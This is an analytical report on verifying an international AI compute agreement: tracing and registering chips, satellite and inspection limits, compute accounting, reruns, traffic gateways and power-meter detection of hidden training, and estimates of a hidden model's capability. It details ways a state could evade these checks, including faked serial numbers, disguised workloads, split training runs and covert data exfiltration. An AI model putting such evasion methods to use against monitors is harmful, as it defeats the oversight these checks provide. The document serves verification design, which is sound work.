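Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. But the facilities in Epoch's catalogue of large data centres house only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million with no known owner. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit seems too low for a state that can redirect its own companies' chips, because a chip with a known owner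 can still be in an unknown place, as the Megaspeed case suggests.

Public lists are particularly incomplete for China. In mid-2025 China's industry ministry put the country's AI computing power at 788 exaFLOP per second, equal to roughly 800,000 H100s at the precision the ministry used. Outsiders can't check this national total without knowing which sites it includes. According to Epoch AI's *Coverage*, Epoch's data on individual clusters included only 10–20% of Chinese computing power from the end of 2020 to the end of 2024, measured against an estimate by the market research firm IDC. The data included about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

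Public lists of data centres had only 10–20% coverage worldwide in early 2025, ranging from 43% for Meta to none for Apple. A data centre's absence from these lists is therefore hardly evidence that anyone is hiding it.

### What satellites show and miss

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the main signs of a large data centre, including electrical substations, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with large round fans on top. Analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. For xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Epoch's method gave 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published capacity was 300. At about 1.5 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, that range would mean 130,000 to 330,000 chips. Colossus had about 200,000.

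A data centre is easier to monitor by satellite during construction than during operation. In April 2025, the company building a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structure was complete, but a satellite image from earlier that month showed that the foundations were unfinished. Images taken during construction can also show where the rows of servers will go, which the roof later hides.

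A satellite photograph doesn't show what chips a building contains, or whether they are running. Some cooling equipment is indoors, and the power plant may be many kilometres away. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centres unless they already knew where to look. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

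Smaller sites are much harder. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions for the three smaller sizes and adds the number of sites that State A would need for 200,000 chips:

| Chips per site (H100-equivalents) | Power | What an observer might see | Sites needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Large cooling plant and substations | 2 |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a surprisingly small building | 20 |
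| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hotel or supermarket | 200 |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A container with ordinary air conditioning | 2,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. This conclusion rests on a single automated classifier, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. An intelligence agency with better images might do better. But the limit depends on a site's power, so if energy efficiency keeps improving at 1.6 times a year, a 10-megawatt site will hold the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in three years.

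Deliberate concealment makes the problem worse. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A state could hide its servers in a steelworks that already has a large power supply and cooling towers. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) considers infrared imaging especially promising, because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can map heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres. But a river can carry the heat away. All 200,000 missing chips would give off about 300 megawatts, which would warm a river flowing at 1,000 cubic metres per second by less than a tenth of a degree.

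### Supplier records and chip registries

The maker of a chip usually knows who bought it, and sometimes where the buyer installed it. Nvidia did a small-scale version of the rival's balance when it counted chips at Megaspeed's sites. It found 86,000 of the 136,000 chips bought, leaving 50,000 missing. Customs records can help trace chips further, although smugglers use shell companies and, as CNAS (2025) describes, have labelled shipments as tea or toys. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests also watching purchases of the other equipment a data centre needs. A company that buys several large transformers and chillers but declares no chips would be worth a visit.

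A registry would combine these scattered records into one list, with the serial number, owner and location of every large AI chip. The seller and the buyer would both report each transfer, so neither could hide one without the other's help. Inspectors would then check whether a random sample of chips were at their listed locations. If State A had secretly moved 200,000 of its 5,000,000 registered chips, 4% of the entries would be false, and a sample of 75 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it had moved only 20,000, inspectors would need to check about 750 chips to have the same chance.

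The calculation assumes that State A can't prepare for the visit. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, told a US House committee in 2025 that smugglers had beaten announced inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers already in China and attaching them to other machines. Inspectors should therefore choose the chips themselves and arrive with little warning.

A secret key stored inside a chip is harder to fake than a label. The chip's maker can put the key there, and the chip uses it to sign replies to messages from a trusted server. The time between message and reply also limits how far the chip can be from the server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. This is too imprecise to identify a building, but it could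 show that a chip was still in the right country. However, if an attacker extracts the key, another machine can reply in the chip's place.

Neither sampling nor signed replies would find a chip that was never on the registry. The smuggled chips in State A's balance are the most likely to be missing from the registry, and the rival can count them least accurately.

### Inspecting a suspect site

When the rival suspects a particular site, perhaps because of an unexplained power line or an insider's tip, it needs the right to inspect it. Inspectors would count the servers, compare their serial numbers with the registry, and measure the power entering the building. If the registered chips account for only half of that power, other equipment is using the rest.

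Baker points out in an earlier study that undeclared chips may also be inside a declared data centre. A state could mix them in with listed ones, put them in an area that supposedly holds no chips, or build a secret room. To check for this, inspectors would compare the building with its floor plans and search for items that shouldn't be there, as nuclear inspectors do. A declared site could be the best hiding place because it already has power and cooling, and a legitimate reason to have both.

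State A could also try to empty a suspect site before inspectors arrive. Ten thousand H100s, at eight to a server, fill 1,250 servers weighing about 160 tonnes. A few trucks could take them away over a weekend, but the cooling pipes and heavy power cables would be harder to remove. The agreement should give inspectors access within a day or two and let the rival watch the exits by satellite until they arrive.

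Random inspections would probably find nothing, because there are too many buildings to search. If 20 of 1,000 plausible sites were hidden data centres, ten random inspections would have an 18% chance of finding at least one. With 200 smaller sites among 30,000, the chance would be about 6%. The rival would do better to save its inspections for good leads. But with each additional site, State A would have more staff to keep quiet and more equipment to buy in secret.

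### How much could a state hide?

The most detailed published estimate of how much computing power a state could hide comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and move nearly all their chips into data centres that both can audit. *Plan A* estimates that if China began a competent effort to divert chips a year before the deal, it could hide 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

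The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone later detects the project. That is more than twice Epoch's median estimate for all compute smuggled into China through 2025, because the scenario projects about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the start of 2029.

The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and investigators trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Auditors in the factories then ensure that new chips go only to monitored sites, so the hidden stock can't grow.

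Astral Codex Ten concludes that at least 98.5% of China's chips would end up at audited sites, but this doesn't follow from the estimate, which is a share of the world's computing. By Epoch's figures, China had about 9% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Hiding 1.4% of the world's total would mean hiding about 15% of China's own, leaving about 85% at audited sites. China's share may change by 2029, but the conclusion holds only if China has nearly all the world's chips.

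The smuggling figures also give some reason to doubt the upper end of the interval. By Epoch's median estimate of 660,000, smugglers had already moved about 3% of the world's computing into China, twice Plan A's upper figure. Much of this probably serves ordinary companies, which could declare it if Beijing told them to. But if a government bought smuggled chips through front companies, Nvidia's customer records couldn't locate them, since the records would end with a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore.

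The forecasters are unsure about their figure. They write that many of the team had different intuitions about covert projects, and they list the subject among their priorities for further research. A member of MIRI's technical governance team guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under MIRI's proposed treaty, but adds that nobody knows. The guess amounts to 0.05% to 2.3% of the roughly 22 million in the world at the end of 2025, which is close to Plan A's interval but slightly wider.

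Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such a deal would require trust, contrary to what has been claimed, because each side would have to trust the other's initial declaration of its computing power, as well as the inspectors and their equipment. This objection is fair, but it applies less to chips that the rival's own companies made and sold.

If the world in State A's example has 40 million H100-equivalents, Plan A's interval runs from 40,000 to 560,000. Hiding 200,000 chips would therefore be well within a competent state's reach. The interval assumes only a year of preparation, but a state that expects an agreement could start earlier. The rival should ask for production, import and purchase records from several years before the talks began, when State A had less reason to falsify them.

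## Checking that declared data centres trained nothing undeclared

Even if every chip is where State A declared it, the company running the chips may be training an undeclared model. So the rival needs to get a record of what the chips did without learning how State A's companies build their models.

The check works like an audit of a company's accounts. Each operator (the company or agency that runs a data centre) logs every large job. The rival adds up the logged work and compares the total with what the chips could have done in that time. A gap can reveal a job that the operator left out. The operator could fill that gap with invented jobs, so the rival also reruns a random sample of the logged jobs to see whether they produce the results in the log.

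### Accounting for 5 million chips

In a 30-day month, State A's 5,000,000 H100-equivalents provide 3.6 billion chip-hours. Its combined log might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Use | Million chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers and staff | 1,944 | 54% |
| Training listed model families | 864 | 24% |
| Small experiments | 396 | 11% |
| Idle or under repair | 252 | 7% |
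| Work unrelated to AI | 72 | 2% |
| Unexplained | 72 | 2% |

The unexplained 2% is equivalent to 100,000 chips running unseen all month. At 40% of peak speed, they could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about three days, which is large enough that the sample clause would require State A to list the model. In a month they could do 10^26 FLOP.

To rule out even one hidden 10^25 FLOP training run a month, the rival would have to bring the unexplained share of State A's computing below 0.2%. If State A could spread the run over a year, the limit would fall to 0.016%, or the equivalent of 800 chips.

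Adding up is nowhere near that accurate, because the rival has to convert the operations in a job into time:

chip-hours = FLOP in the job ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × share of peak achieved)

At 40% of an H100's peak performance, a 10^25 FLOP job takes 6.9 million chip-hours. If State A's engineers achieve 40.8%, they finish with 2% of that time left over for other work. A rival that assumed 40% would miss this work, even though its estimate was off by less than one percentage point. Baker and colleagues note that the share of peak achieved ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software. The rival could assume that every operator is as efficient as possible, but then an honest company with inefficient software would be unable to account for all its chip-hours.

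### Rerunning a sample

Reruns can be much more precise. Suppose the rival picks chip-hours at random and reruns part of the job logged for each one. If 2% of the log is invented, 149 picks give a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. If 0.016% is invented, the rival needs about 19,000 picks for the same chance. That is a lot for human inspectors, but in the MIRI working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of workloads a day.

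To check a training job, the rival picks two neighbouring checkpoints. A computer the rival trusts loads the earlier one, repeats the training steps on the same data, and compares the result with the later one. To check that a model served customers as logged, the computer reruns a sample of their prompts.

A match shows that the logged job would produce the logged result. The rival also has to know that the operator couldn't have produced the same records with less computation than the logged job needs. Baker and colleagues describe several safeguards, such as drawing the starting weights and the order of the training data at random, so that the operator can't choose them to suit a forgery. The rival can also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it supposedly saw last. Researchers have tried these safeguards in only a few experiments, and nobody has proved that they stop every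 forgery.

Honest reruns can also fail to match, because chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes how they are rounded. This problem is shrinking. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) report in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes a frontier model's calculations exactly repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed.

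A rerun doesn't show how long the original job took or which chips ran it, so an operator could log a real job but overstate its length. To catch that, the rival needs evidence from the chips, the cables or the power supply.

### Evidence from the chips

Many chips have secure boot, a feature that lets them start only with approved system software. Baker and colleagues explain how this could produce a log that the operator can't edit. The approved software would record each job's code, data and resulting weights in a certificate, and the chip would sign the certificate with a secret key. The chip would also count the certificates it signed, so if the count was 412 and the operator handed over 411, an inspector would know that a job was missing.

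The rival does not need to see any code or weights. A related feature, Confidential Computing, could run a pass-or-fail test, like the one proposed for classified models, on encrypted data inside the chip. The UK's AI Security Institute has used the feature in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

This would be the most precise evidence if both states could trust the chips. In 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that the security features in the current and next generations of AI chips were unlikely to be robust. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology, and engineers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware. Replacing State A's chips at $30,000 each would cost $150 billion. The approved software would also have to recognise model weights that an operator had disguised as other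 data, which is an unsolved problem. In the MIRI draft, Cankaya recommends that researchers give very low priority to making AI chips that two rival states could both trust.

### Evidence from the cables

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to its weights. A recording device on the cables, called a network tap, could pick up this traffic, and an undeclared training run would appear as exchanges that no logged job explains. But at 100 gigabytes per second, a typical rate between servers, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to record random samples. Baker and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out how to tell from such samples whether a cluster ran only the declared program. Tapping the even faster links between individual chips would mean redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the machine.

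Recording what enters and leaves the building is easier. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026, all outside traffic passes through a gateway. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either, and computes hashes of the contents. Only the hashes go to the rival, over a cable fitted with a passive glass splitter. The splitter gives the operator a copy of the signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving.

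The operator stores the traffic. The rival can later pick any hash of that traffic, and the operator must produce the matching data and show which logged job it came from. If someone sent a secretly trained model out of the data centre, no logged job would account for that data. The gateway would not detect a model that stayed inside.

Some leakage would remain, because a model's answers vary slightly in ways that a checker has to tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could smuggle out about 40 megabits of data per second this way, enough to copy out a two-terabyte model in under five days. Making the answers exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

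Nobody has built the gateway. In its designers' simulation, it handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. But other engineers have built devices that clean traffic at that speed, and stock exchanges already tap and timestamp their traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

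The MIRI draft adds a way to check the hashes without revealing the traffic behind them. When the rival challenges a hash, the operator feeds the matching data into a sealed audit room inside its own building. The room contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the rival and one by a third party. Each cluster reruns the job, and a verdict leaves the room only if they all agree. If the operator can't produce the data, it fails the challenge. If the rerun gives a different result, the two sides investigate, since the cause could be a false log or a technical fault.

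When a data centre is serving a model, a tap around a group of a few hundred chips could capture the text going in and out. Training spreads across many such groups, so the tap might have to surround the whole cluster.

### Evidence from the power supply

Power meters are simple, and the rival can supply its own. They could help determine both how much computing a chip did and what kind.

The evidence on whether power draw can reveal how much computing a data centre has done is discouraging. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy that Nvidia's A100 chips use per operation. Even within a single number format, it varied by a factor of two depending on the data being processed. An operator who does the declared work with less energy than expected can therefore use the rest for hidden work while keeping the total consistent with the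 declaration.

Let h be the share of a chip's capacity that the declared work uses. By their measurements, the energy reading leaves room for hidden work equal to 2.14h + 0.26 of the chip's capacity. The chip's free time leaves room for 2(1 − h), because hidden work could use a number format that runs twice as fast. Hidden work has to fit within both limits, and the room is greatest at h = 0.42, where each limit is about 1.16. In the worst case, then, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. Further knowledge reduces the figure:

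| What the rival knows, cumulatively | Most hidden work it can't rule out |
|---|---|
| Power used and number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Energy the declared work should take, from reruns | 34% |
| Hidden work is as costly as the two realistic workloads tested | 7.1% |
| The chip was warm and in use throughout | 5.9% |

The second row depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which no outside party can reliably observe today. If the clock speed is unknown, reruns leave the figure at around 100%. Even 5.9% is about three times State A's unexplained 2%.

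These are upper limits, and a real operator might not reach them. In a demonstration, Kimpson and colleagues hid work worth 41% of a chip's capacity, but the declared work used only about a fifth of that capacity. If State A declared that all its chips were that idle, the rival would reasonably ask why it had bought so many. Kimpson and colleagues have not extended the calculation from one chip to a whole facility.

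Meters are much better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current drawn by a single chip 1,610 times, across 17 open models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. They used labelled examples to teach a program to recognise training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) did much the same with readings from sensors inside the chips, but an operator might be able to falsify those readings.

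Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a program only on recordings of the declared work. The program flagged anything that looked different, so the rival would not have to anticipate every way of disguising undeclared work. The test used one H200 GPU and a very small model of 168 million weights.

All three studies need a sensor for every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one meter for the whole building would be enough. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. A meter that takes two readings a second is fast enough to detect this pattern.

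| Study | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar model families | Detection fell to 48–88% against one disguise, until a second test restored it to at least 98% |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98% accuracy on nine chip types | Fell to 43–87% against the hardest disguised cases |
| Kimpson | Caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically in 3 seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours | Needs complete and honest recordings of the declared work |
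| Kimpson and colleagues | Detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | Simulated power data |

The 188 episodes are the most impressive result, but the method depends on its reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor's alarm was on for almost all the time the chip was idle, so an inspector would soon notice the mistake. When the recordings included some training, the monitor could fail to raise any alarm during hidden training. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings closely, and probably repeat them whenever the operator changed its software.

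More chips also raise more false alarms. At one every 8.8 hours per chip, 5 million chips would raise about 570,000 an hour. The per-chip rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but the rival clearly couldn't investigate so many alarms individually. It would have to look for thousands of connected chips raising the alarm together, as they would in a large training run.

The building-level meter would produce fewer alarms, about three a day per site at the 1% rate. It is also harder to evade over a longer period. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87% of disguised runs, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases. In small experiments, that disguise required 93–267% more compute to train an equally good model. If the same held at full scale, hiding a 10^25 FLOP run would take about two to four times as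 much compute. However, the simulated training run accounted for 90% of the peak power of the site's AI work, and the normal background included several small training runs. A hidden job using 2% of a site's power would probably look like part of that background.

### From jobs to models

Each training entry in a complete log of jobs should give the hash of the weights the job started from and the hash of the weights it produced, so that inspectors can derive a list of models from the log. The entries then form a family tree. If an operator splits a run into ten jobs, each too small to report, the tree still connects them, because each job starts from the weights that the last one produced. Every branch that exceeds 10^25 FLOP in total should lead to a model family in State A's declaration.

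Serving entries should give the hash of the weights that the chips loaded. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring a declared training history for any model in large-scale use. A stolen model would fail this test, as would one trained at a hidden site and then run at a declared one. The rival could also check whether an unlisted model is in memory. Cankaya describes having the operator fill a machine's memory with random data, then demanding random pieces of that data back within a strict time limit. The machine couldn't keep a large model in memory and still answer correctly. Filling the main memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take several hours.

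Reinforcement learning is the hardest kind of training to detect, because the model's practice attempts at tasks can take up most of the computing, and a chip producing them does the same work as one answering customers. Kimpson's tests did not include reinforcement learning. The building-level study modelled training as a steady cycle of about one second, which may be a poor match for reinforcement learning's long stretches of generating attempts with occasional updates to the model.

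Traffic on the cables offers better clues. A model serving customers can keep the same weights for weeks, but a model in reinforcement learning repeatedly needs new ones, which must be sent to the chips that generate its practice attempts. For a trillion-weight model, a full update is about two terabytes, so a tap around those chips would record a series of large files with unfamiliar hashes. A second, weaker clue is that answers to customers leave the building, while practice attempts stay inside. It is weaker because a company's own staff and agents also use models internally, and models produce long chains of reasoning that customers never see.

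Reruns can settle some of the remaining cases, because the prompts would be visible in the audit room, where a customer's question could be distinguished from a practice problem with a scoring program attached. But randomly shuffling the training data doesn't work as a safeguard when a model trains on practice problems, because the model generates the data as it learns. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the data was generated instead.

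The agreement could make the distinction less important by treating practice attempts as part of the training run they serve. The sample clause already counts the compute that other models use to produce training data. If chips load weights that don't match any declared version, the rival should count those chips' computation as training until the operator shows otherwise.

### Can the rival get below 2%?

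Whether these checks would detect hidden training depends on how State A arranges it. If 100,000 chips at one site trained a secret model all month, all their log entries for that month would be false. A random sample of a few hundred entries to rerun would almost certainly include a false one, and the building's power use would probably show the pattern typical of training.

If State A instead took 2% of the time of every chip in the country, the missing work at each site would be well within the error of any power meter. But to train one model together, the chips would have to exchange updates to its weights, and traffic between buildings would pass through the gateways. State A could reduce that traffic with some loss of efficiency, or train separate smaller models at each site.

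Finding a concentrated training run on 100,000 chips therefore looks achievable within a few years, if someone builds the gateways and audit rooms and tests them at a real data centre. Only secure chips look able to rule out training on 800 scattered chips. The rival could do neither today, because published trials cover only single chips and simulated buildings.

### Cost, spying and foreign hardware

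Companies will object to the cost. Cankaya thinks monitoring has to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At $30,000 a chip, that means less than $15 billion for State A, and ideally less than $1.5 billion. Putting a sensor on each rack instead of each chip would save money but increase the measurement error. Reruns would add less, since repeating 0.1% of all the work would occupy about 5,000 chips.

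A more serious objection is that the rival would be installing recording equipment inside State A's most valuable buildings. Hashes reveal little beyond how busy a site is, but sensors close to a chip can reveal more. Researchers have worked out the structure of a model from a chip's magnetic signals, so a fast current sensor might also be usable for spying. The recordings should stay in the building, with only alarms going to the rival. A slow meter on the main power supply reveals less, though it could still show when a large training run began and ended.

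The audit room carries the greatest risk, because the rival's own computers handle model weights and customer data there. Even a deliberate fault could pass the rival about one bit of information, so Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on how many faults each side may have. The room might need only three racks, so State A could guard it far more strictly than an entire data centre.

Each side will also distrust hardware that the other side made, with good reason. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding parts that a microscope would easily show. Arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The Oxford and MIRI designs avoid the problem by having each side check the other's results on its own computers.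 The only parts both must trust are simple ones, such as glass splitters, which either side can take away and examine. Even an untrusted AI chip can do the reruns if it never receives the expected result, because it then can't fake a match.

None of this equipment can show what the chips did before it was installed. State A may already have finished training a secret model by then, and the rival would have no chance to notice the model until someone loaded it onto a monitored chip.

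## How capable a hidden model could be

If State A finished training a secret model before monitoring began, the rival can only estimate what the missing chips could have produced. Working out the size of the largest possible training run is fairly easy. Most of the uncertainty comes from judging how capable a model that run could produce.

### From missing chips to a training run

The compute available to a hidden run is

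FLOP = chips × speed × utilisation × time

Speed here means peak speed, and utilisation is the share of it that the engineers achieve. The rival's central estimate is that 200,000 H100-equivalents are missing from State A's declaration. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, they could perform

200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP

At the top of the rival's range, 500,000 missing chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^27.

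Ninety days is a realistic length, since outside estimates for the largest runs are usually three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). The other inputs could raise or lower the result. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would double both figures if the engineers could train that way throughout. Adding the unexplained work at known sites, equivalent to another 100,000 chips, would raise the central figure to 9 × 10^26. But if State A had to use two-thirds of its hidden chip time for experiments and failed attempts, only 2 × 10^26 would remain for the final run, and less if the chips were scattered over many small sites with slow connections.

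Developers rarely publish their training compute, so the figures available for comparison are patchy:

| Training run | FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | About 2 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Grok 4, from xAI (July 2025) | About 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | No more than 10^26 | Anthropic, December 2026 |
| Hidden run on 200,000 chips | 6 × 10^26 | Formula above |
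| Hidden run on 500,000 chips | 1.6 × 10^27 | Formula above |

Many of the Claude models used "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, according to a statement quoted by backslashN, though Nesov thinks Mythos, Fable and Opus 5.5 may have used more. The largest training runs anywhere may be bigger still. Epoch AI has studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold each year. At that rate, a developer that matched Grok 4 in July 2025 would have reached about 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026.

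A shortage of chips would not keep State A's hidden project from reaching the frontier. Even the central estimate of the project's compute is at least six times that of most of the year's Claude models.

### How much more a FLOP buys each year

A rival can infer little about a model's capability from a FLOP count unless it also knows how well the developer used the compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares publicly known training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of the two and gave them ten fairly easy tests. By 2025, better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut the compute needed by a factor of about 44,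 or 1.9 per year.

These models used at most 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of a 10^26 run. Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter less for large models, which can absorb poor text as well as good. Other improvements matter more at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves 10% of training compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A tiny covert project would gain little from such a design, but State A's project, at 6 × 10^26 FLOP, would get nearly all of the benefit.

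Davidson also mentions rumours that leading companies improve their efficiency tenfold each year. He guesses that companies get this figure by estimating how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model. That comparison overstates the gains from new methods that work best on large runs, though Davidson thinks the bias is small. Rumours are poor evidence, but the rival can't dismiss them because the companies' best methods are secret. A cautious estimate therefore has to cover efficiency gains of 1.9 to 10 times a year.

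This is a serious problem for fixed compute thresholds, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the sample clause. If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.9 in a year, a developer can match today's 10^25 FLOP model next year with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If it improves tenfold, 10^24 FLOP is enough. The threshold would have to fall just as fast to keep covering equally capable models.

### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

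Recent figures from OpenAI suggest the higher rates are at least possible. METR's Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published pretraining losses and found a break in February 2026. Since then, loss has fallen about seven times faster than from 2022 through 2025. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the calculation, so it didn't create the break.

Standard scaling laws predict the opposite, because each further fall in loss should take more compute than the last. If a developer's methods stayed the same and its compute grew steadily, its curve would flatten. Either OpenAI's training runs grew much faster than before, its methods improved a great deal, or both. The losses alone aren't enough to tell which.

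If better methods did most of the work, the effect on thresholds is large. OpenAI's researchers found in 2020 that loss fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. By that rule, going from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would take about 31 times more compute with unchanged methods:

(0.904 ÷ 0.761)^(1/0.05) ≈ 31

If the whole improvement came from better methods, a developer could therefore do with 10^26 FLOP what would once have required 3 × 10^27. The rule came from different text and much smaller models, so it may not hold for OpenAI's code. With an exponent of −0.1, the compute required would fall by a factor of about six rather than 30.

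gw offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then put two years of research and a lot of unused compute into a few models at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the first of them, known as Spud, in similar terms. On this account the rapid fall is mostly a catch-up, and should slow down. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. thezvi doubts that this explains the break but allows that it could.

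gw's explanation seems plausible, but it offers a rival little comfort. A developer that had barely moved on this measure for two years made a large jump within months. Someone who extrapolated from the flat part of the curve would have badly underestimated the next model, and a hidden project could also save up new methods and apply them all at once.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. From a loss of 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in five or six months at the recent rate, but in roughly three to four years at the old one.

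### Starting from someone else's model

A hidden project could start from State A's own declared model instead of random weights, because a ministry could ask the company to hand the model over. All 6 × 10^26 FLOP could then go into improving a model that was already near the frontier. This case should worry the rival most, because it requires no theft and few people outside the project would need to know.

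A state without strong AI companies can take the same shortcut by using open weights. Stolen weights could provide a larger gain. The rival can work out the effect of a theft because it knows how far its own best model is ahead of State A's declared one. If the rival's model is eight months ahead and State A has copied it, State A's hidden model is at least eight months ahead of its declared one, however few chips are unaccounted for.

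Distillation is slower than copying weights, but it needs only the stronger model's answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported two attempts to improve the same open model with 32 billion weights. The model scored 47% on a set of American competition mathematics problems after reinforcement learning, and 73% when trained instead on answers written by a much larger DeepSeek model.

The compute needed to learn from such answers is tiny. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Suppose State A collects 10 million answers from a stronger model, averaging 10,000 tokens each, and trains a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time:

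6 × 10^11 × 10^11 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

The 200,000 missing chips could do this in about 13 minutes. The stronger model has to be run to produce the answers, but if State A buys the answers from a foreign company, that computation happens on the company's chips and never appears in State A's compute accounts.

A distilled model is usually somewhat weaker than its teacher. Distillation can bring a weak project close to the best available model with little compute, but the project has to do its own training to surpass that model. An estimate of the hidden model's greatest possible lead should therefore depend more on which weights State A could start from than on distillation.

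### Reinforcement learning and running costs

Much of o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o on Anthropic's capability index came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica noted. On Epoch AI's public version of the index, the highest score rose from 147 in April 2025 to about 159 in March 2026, or roughly 13 points a year. If a point represents about the same gain on both versions, o3's lead equals about 20 months of progress at that pace.

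nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each got this boost at a different time. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. One explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reached Anthropic about a year later. If so, a developer can have a method for a year before a leading competitor gets the full benefit from it, even when everyone in the field has heard of it.

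A compute total includes reinforcement learning if the rival counts every operation, but the rival can't tell from the total whether the engineers used an unusually effective method. The gains from reinforcement learning are also uneven across tasks. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of its four measures of capability around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems for which a model gets five attempts at working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task. A hidden model that State A trained mainly on hacking could therefore be far better than the declared one at cyberattacks but only slightly better at biology.

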